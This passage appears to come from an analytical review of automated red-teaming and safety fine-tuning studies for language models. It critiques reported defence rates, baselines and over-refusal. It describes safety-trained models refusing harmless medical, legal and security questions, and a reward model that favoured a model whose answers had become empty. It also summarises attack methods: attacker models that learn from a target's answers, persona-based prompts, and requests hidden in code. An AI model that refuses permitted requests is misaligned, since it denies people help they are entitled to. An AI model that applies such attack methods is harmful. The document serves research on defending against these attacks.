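In the example, suppose retraining lowers A's reward from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves B's at 0.8. The ideal share of B then rises from 27% to 99.9%. The latest attacker would hardly ever generate A, so the final training needs prompts from every round.

Yun and colleagues used an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters and four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion. For each method, they collected 1,024 prompts, trained the original target to refuse them, and tested it against prompts from all six methods. The defence rate is the share of attacks that did not produce an answer the classifier labelled harmful.

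The average defence rate was 39.59% without safety training, 91.00% after training on GFlowNet's prompts and 99.71% after training on those from Active Attacks. Retraining the target added 1 hour 18 minutes, or about 6%, to a search of 22 hours 34 minutes. The table shows defence rates by attack source, averaged over the four targets and three runs. "Imitation" prompts come from an attacker that learnt to copy existing harmful prompts.

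| Trained on | Imitation | REINFORCE | PPO | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5 | 7.9 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Imitation | 99.3 | 35.3 | 51.9 | 25.6 | 23.3 |
| GFlowNet | 99.7 | 93.4 | 83.6 | 97.9 | 71.9 |
| Active Attacks | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 |

The overall averages include a sixth source, an attacker that saw five examples of harmful prompts but had no further training. Its results nearly matched those in the imitation column.

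The 39.59% average therefore combines very different results, as the original models already blocked about 98% of the imitation prompts but only about 10% of those from the four attackers that had learnt from the target's answers. Active Attacks' final lead of 8.7 points over GFlowNet depends heavily on the choice of tests, since just over half of it comes from Active Attacks' own prompts, which resemble its training data. Without either method's own prompts, the averages are 94.1% for GFlowNet and 99.7% for Active Attacks.

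Even that smaller lead depends heavily on a few runs. The reported mean and standard deviation imply that the Gemma model trained on GFlowNet's prompts blocked all of PPO's prompts in two runs and none in the third.

### The 400-fold ratio

On the Qwen target, 31.28% of Active Attacks' prompts got past the model trained on GFlowNet's prompts, while 0.07% of GFlowNet's prompts got past the model trained with Active Attacks. These figures measure different attacks on differently trained models, so they are not before-and-after results. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Active Attacks* nevertheless presents them as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400-fold.

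The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is close to zero. If each of the three runs used 1,024 test prompts, 0.07% is about two successful prompts in total, and two more would have halved the ratio. The ratio is about 40 on Gemma and 120 on Mistral, and it is undefined on Llama because no GFlowNet prompt succeeded. The difference between the two rates is much steadier, at 24 to 31 percentage points on all four targets, which is a large advantage but far smaller in practice than 400-fold suggests.

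### The missing random baseline

GFlowNet is also a targeted method, because its attacker learns from the target's answers. Comparing it with Active Attacks therefore tests whether the target should change during the search, not whether searching for failures beats using randomly drawn harmful prompts.

The imitation prompts are the closest to untargeted data, because their attacker copied two public collections without any feedback from the target. Training on them raised the average defence rate only from 39.59% to 55.78%. But they are a weak baseline, because the original models already refused nearly all such prompts and had little to learn from them. A random sample from a large collection of successful attacks would have been a stronger baseline.

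Yun and colleagues also used prompts aimed at the smallest Qwen model to train nine other models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The imitation prompts did better here, giving a higher defence rate than GFlowNet's on five of the nine. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, for example, the rates were 76.0% and 61.9%. These differences are uncertain because results often varied by more than 10 points between runs, but they suggest that attacks tailored to one fixed model can be a poor choice for training its successors. Active Attacks' prompts gave at least 97% on all nine. The tests reused attacks aimed at the small Qwen model, so they do not show how well the larger models would resist attacks aimed at them.

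The other experiments do not separate the effects of the three changes. Adding Active Attacks to REINFORCE and PPO also produced stronger attackers, and diversity rose before levelling off at about five rounds, but Yun and colleagues did not test either resetting the attacker or retraining the target on its own. Restarting the attacker several times might have produced more varied attacks even against a fixed model.

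### One classifier in three roles

The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, provided the reward, labeled each attack as a success or failure, and sorted the prompts into categories. If it mislabels a harmless answer as harmful, the attacker will learn to exploit the error and the evaluation will count the result as a success. Some of the successful attacks listed in the paper are ordinary questions about medical treatment, the law or protecting one's own network. Safety training on these prompts teaches the target model to refuse questions it should answer.

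In one of Oh and colleagues' preference-training runs, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The reward model used in training still ranked the trained model's answers above the original's more than 70% of the time.

Yun and colleagues repeated the search with a different classifier. Attacks succeeded 87.35% of the time with Active Attacks and 82.03% with GFlowNet, so the method does not depend on Llama Guard 2. But this test replaces the classifier without adding an independent judge. The paper also reports the same figure, 87.35% ± 0.15, for an experiment with the original classifier, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

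They did not measure how often the trained models refused harmless requests, even though a model that refused every request would have a defence rate of 100%. They found little change on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, but a model can pass those and still refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

The study's prompts had at most 20 tokens, so the tests also leave out long attacks that hide a request inside a story or code. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how safety training transfers to other kinds of attack. In that paper, an attacker model writes prompts from the viewpoint of invented people, such as engineers or pharmacists, and a second model keeps the prompts most likely to defeat several small chat models.

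Diao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of these prompts paired with refusals, along with 7,000 ordinary instructions. On new prompts from the same attacker, the attack success rate fell from 70.37% to 0.37%. It fell from 44.55% to 19.35% on attacks that rewrite a request and embed it in another task, and rose slightly, from 2.56% to 3.66%, on attacks that encode requests in computer code. A model can therefore block nearly all familiar attacks but a much smaller share of unfamiliar ones. They did not test for over-refusal or train on a random selection of other harmful prompts.

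### Selecting prompts that the target barely handles

*DART* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) also updates the attacker and the target in rounds, but adds a rule for choosing what the target learns from. The attacker rewrites harmful prompts from a pool of 225,263. It trains on rewrites that produced unsafe answers and whose wording overlaps little with earlier rewrites. The target answers each rewrite several times, and two reward models score the answers for safety and helpfulness. If exactly one answer is good enough on both, the target trains on that answer. This rule favours prompts that are hard for the target but that it can sometimes answer well.

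People judged 34.3% of the original target's answers to a public set of harmful prompts to be violations. The rate fell to 20% after training with the researchers' version of MART, an earlier multi-round method, and to 16% after DART. The paper reports these as relative reductions of 41.7% and 53.4%. The four-point difference between the two methods would be about 1.6 standard errors if people had rated 500 answers from each model.

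Jiang and colleagues added the diversity rule for the attacker and the active-learning rule for the target to MART, separately and together. Each rule improved safety, and using both improved it most. This comes close to isolating the effect of selection, but MART is not a random baseline because it favours easy prompts. It takes one answer to each prompt and keeps the pair if the answer is good enough. A prompt that the target answers well 90% of the time therefore has a 90% chance of being kept, compared with 10% for a prompt that it answers well 10% of the time. With four attempts per prompt, DART's rule would select the easier prompt about 0.4% of the time and the harder one about 29%. DART's advantage may come partly from avoiding MART's bias towards easy prompts, which a random sample of the prompts would also avoid.

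Scoring quality mattered more than the selection rule. With a safety reward model trained on the original noisy labels, the violation rate was 35% for MART and 32.7% for DART, about the same as with no safety training. With 7,837 relabelled examples, the rates fell to 20% and 16%. Better labels cut violations by 15 to 17 percentage points, while switching from MART's selection rule to DART's cut them by 2 to 4.

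Jiang and colleagues also built a more aggressive attacker, which selected its training examples by how much a rewrite lowered the safety of the target's answers. In later rounds it broke the original target more effectively than the diverse attacker. But as in question answering, the most successful attacks were not the best training data, and training against the diverse attacker tended to produce a safer model. Jiang and colleagues tracked helpfulness with a reward model but did not test over-refusal.

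### The hardest prompts against a random half

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, compared targeted selection with a random selection of the same size. They took 5,000 jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request with role-play or a similar device) from a public dataset. Two Llama chat models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, answered each prompt 64 times, and three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful.

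The researchers kept the prompts that had produced both harmful and harmless answers, about 2,400 for each model. They then trained one version of the model on the half that had most often produced harmful answers and another on a random half. Any prompt in both halves had the same harmless answer, so only the choice of prompts differed. They trained two more versions with an equal number of harmless prompts added, written to look like jailbreaks and paired with helpful answers. The table shows percentages.

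| Model and training prompts | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no extra training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| 8B, random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| 8B, hardest half + harmless | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| 8B, random half + harmless | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| 3B, no extra training | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
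| 3B, hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| 3B, random half | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| 3B, hardest half + harmless | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| 3B, random half + harmless | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Without harmless prompts in the training data, selection made little difference. Models trained on either half stopped nearly all jailbreaks, but they learnt to refuse almost anything that looked like one, as well as a third to a half of plain harmless prompts. A control model trained on the same number of ordinary prompts did not show this increase in refusals. Active Attacks also trained its final models only on refusals, so those models, despite their near-perfect defence rates, may also have refused many harmless prompts.

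With harmless prompts added, models trained on the hardest half stopped more attacks than those trained on the random half, but also refused more harmless prompts that resembled attacks. The larger model stopped 28 more of every 1,000 jailbreaks and refused 190 more of every 1,000 jailbreak-like harmless prompts. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, each extra attack stopped would come with about seven extra refusals of harmless prompts on the larger model and about four on the smaller one.

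Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which includes easier prompts, teaches the model to make finer distinctions. Selecting hard prompts may instead just make the model more cautious. Among the four trained versions of the larger model, whenever successful attacks fell, refusals of jailbreak-like prompts rose. A team might get the same trade-off from a random half by adding fewer harmless prompts, but the researchers did not try this.

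The random half was also partly targeted, because the researchers had already removed more than half of the original 5,000 prompts for never producing a harmful answer. The experiment therefore does not show what a random sample of all 5,000 would have achieved. Finding the hard prompts took 320,000 answers per model, and the researchers trained each version only once.

### Selection by uncertainty

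In experiments by Oh and colleagues, selecting prompts by uncertainty brought no consistent gain over selecting them at random. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random selection did better on all three models. On Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 85.1% of the time with random selection and 66.4% with uncertainty selection. The corresponding rates were 85.5% and 78.5% on Llama-3.2-3B, and 68.5% and 65.1% on Gemma-2B. Scores on general benchmarks rose slightly more with uncertainty selection.

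*ActiveDPO* (2025) reports the opposite for general preference training. Across several models and datasets, training on the 50 examples its method selected per round consistently led to answers with higher reward scores than training on randomly selected examples. The method also beat an earlier uncertainty-based method of the kind that Oh and colleagues tested, so the choice of selection rule may explain part of the disagreement. The gain is in reward scores for general answers, and it is unclear whether it would carry over to refusing harmful requests.

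### Selection for variety

Spreading a small number of safety examples over different kinds of harm has worked better. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied how to keep a model safe while training it on ordinary instructions, which can weaken its earlier safety training. They added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 2 7B with three ways of choosing the safety examples. "Balanced" takes equal numbers of refusals from each category of harm, and "typical" takes the refusals closest to the centre of each category.

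| Safety examples | Random | Balanced | Typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 | 46.3 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| 350 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Balanced selection beat random selection at every size, but its lead shrank from 7 points at 150 examples to less than 1 point at 500. By interpolation, 150 balanced examples did about as well as 200 random ones. Balanced selection also gave lower harm scores than random selection on four other models, at both 50 and 100 examples. Typical selection did nearly 5 points worse than random selection at 350 examples but better at 250 and 500, so the result at 350 may be due to chance.

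The balanced rule both balances the categories and requires refusals. At 150 examples, balancing the categories without requiring refusals gave 23.4%, so each seems to account for about half the gain. Selecting only refusals might also make the model refuse too much. Pham and colleagues found that over-refusal increased with the number of safety examples, which is a reason to prefer a small, well-chosen set if it gives the same protection.

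Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, measured variety inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics such as biological weapons. A feature counted as safety-related if harmful prompts activated it more often than ordinary ones did. The rule then repeatedly picked the prompt with the highest value of

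number of new safety features / number of words

Without dividing by word count, long prompts score higher because they activate more features. A 200-word prompt with 40 new features would outscore a 20-word prompt with 10, but per word they score 0.2 and 0.5. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,200 prompts chosen in each way. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers across three tests of simple harmful requests and three of jailbreaks.

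| Prompts selected | Simple requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.4 | 21.8 |
| Most new features | 6.5 | 15.4 |
| Most new features per word | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| Fewest features | 3.7 | 22.7 |

Selecting examples with the most features improved results on jailbreaks, which tend to be long, but worsened results on simple requests. Dividing the feature count by length removed this bias toward long examples and beat random selection on all six tests. The gain on jailbreaks is substantial, but the gain on simple requests is less certain because even selecting examples with the fewest features did slightly better than random there.

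A second comparison in the paper is less favourable to selection. Li and colleagues trained the same model on 2,400 harmful prompts chosen by their rule and, separately, on a random 2,400 from TRIDENT-Edge, the source of their own harmful set. With the selected prompts, the model gave 2.1% unsafe answers and refused 56.5% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. With the random prompts, the figures were 2.3% and 52.0%. Selection therefore barely improved safety and slightly increased over-refusal. Replacing half of the selected prompts with difficult harmless ones had a much larger effect, cutting refusals to 27.7% but raising unsafe answers to 4.4%.

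The random 2,400 were also nearly as effective as the full dataset of 19,000 prompts, which resulted in 2.0% unsafe answers. A small selected set matching a large one is therefore weak evidence that the selection rule helped. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that about 700 examples selected from 40,000 gave safety comparable to the full set, and that selecting with keyword rules or a language-model judge took thousands more examples to do the same. Those comparisons don't show whether 700 random examples would have been enough.
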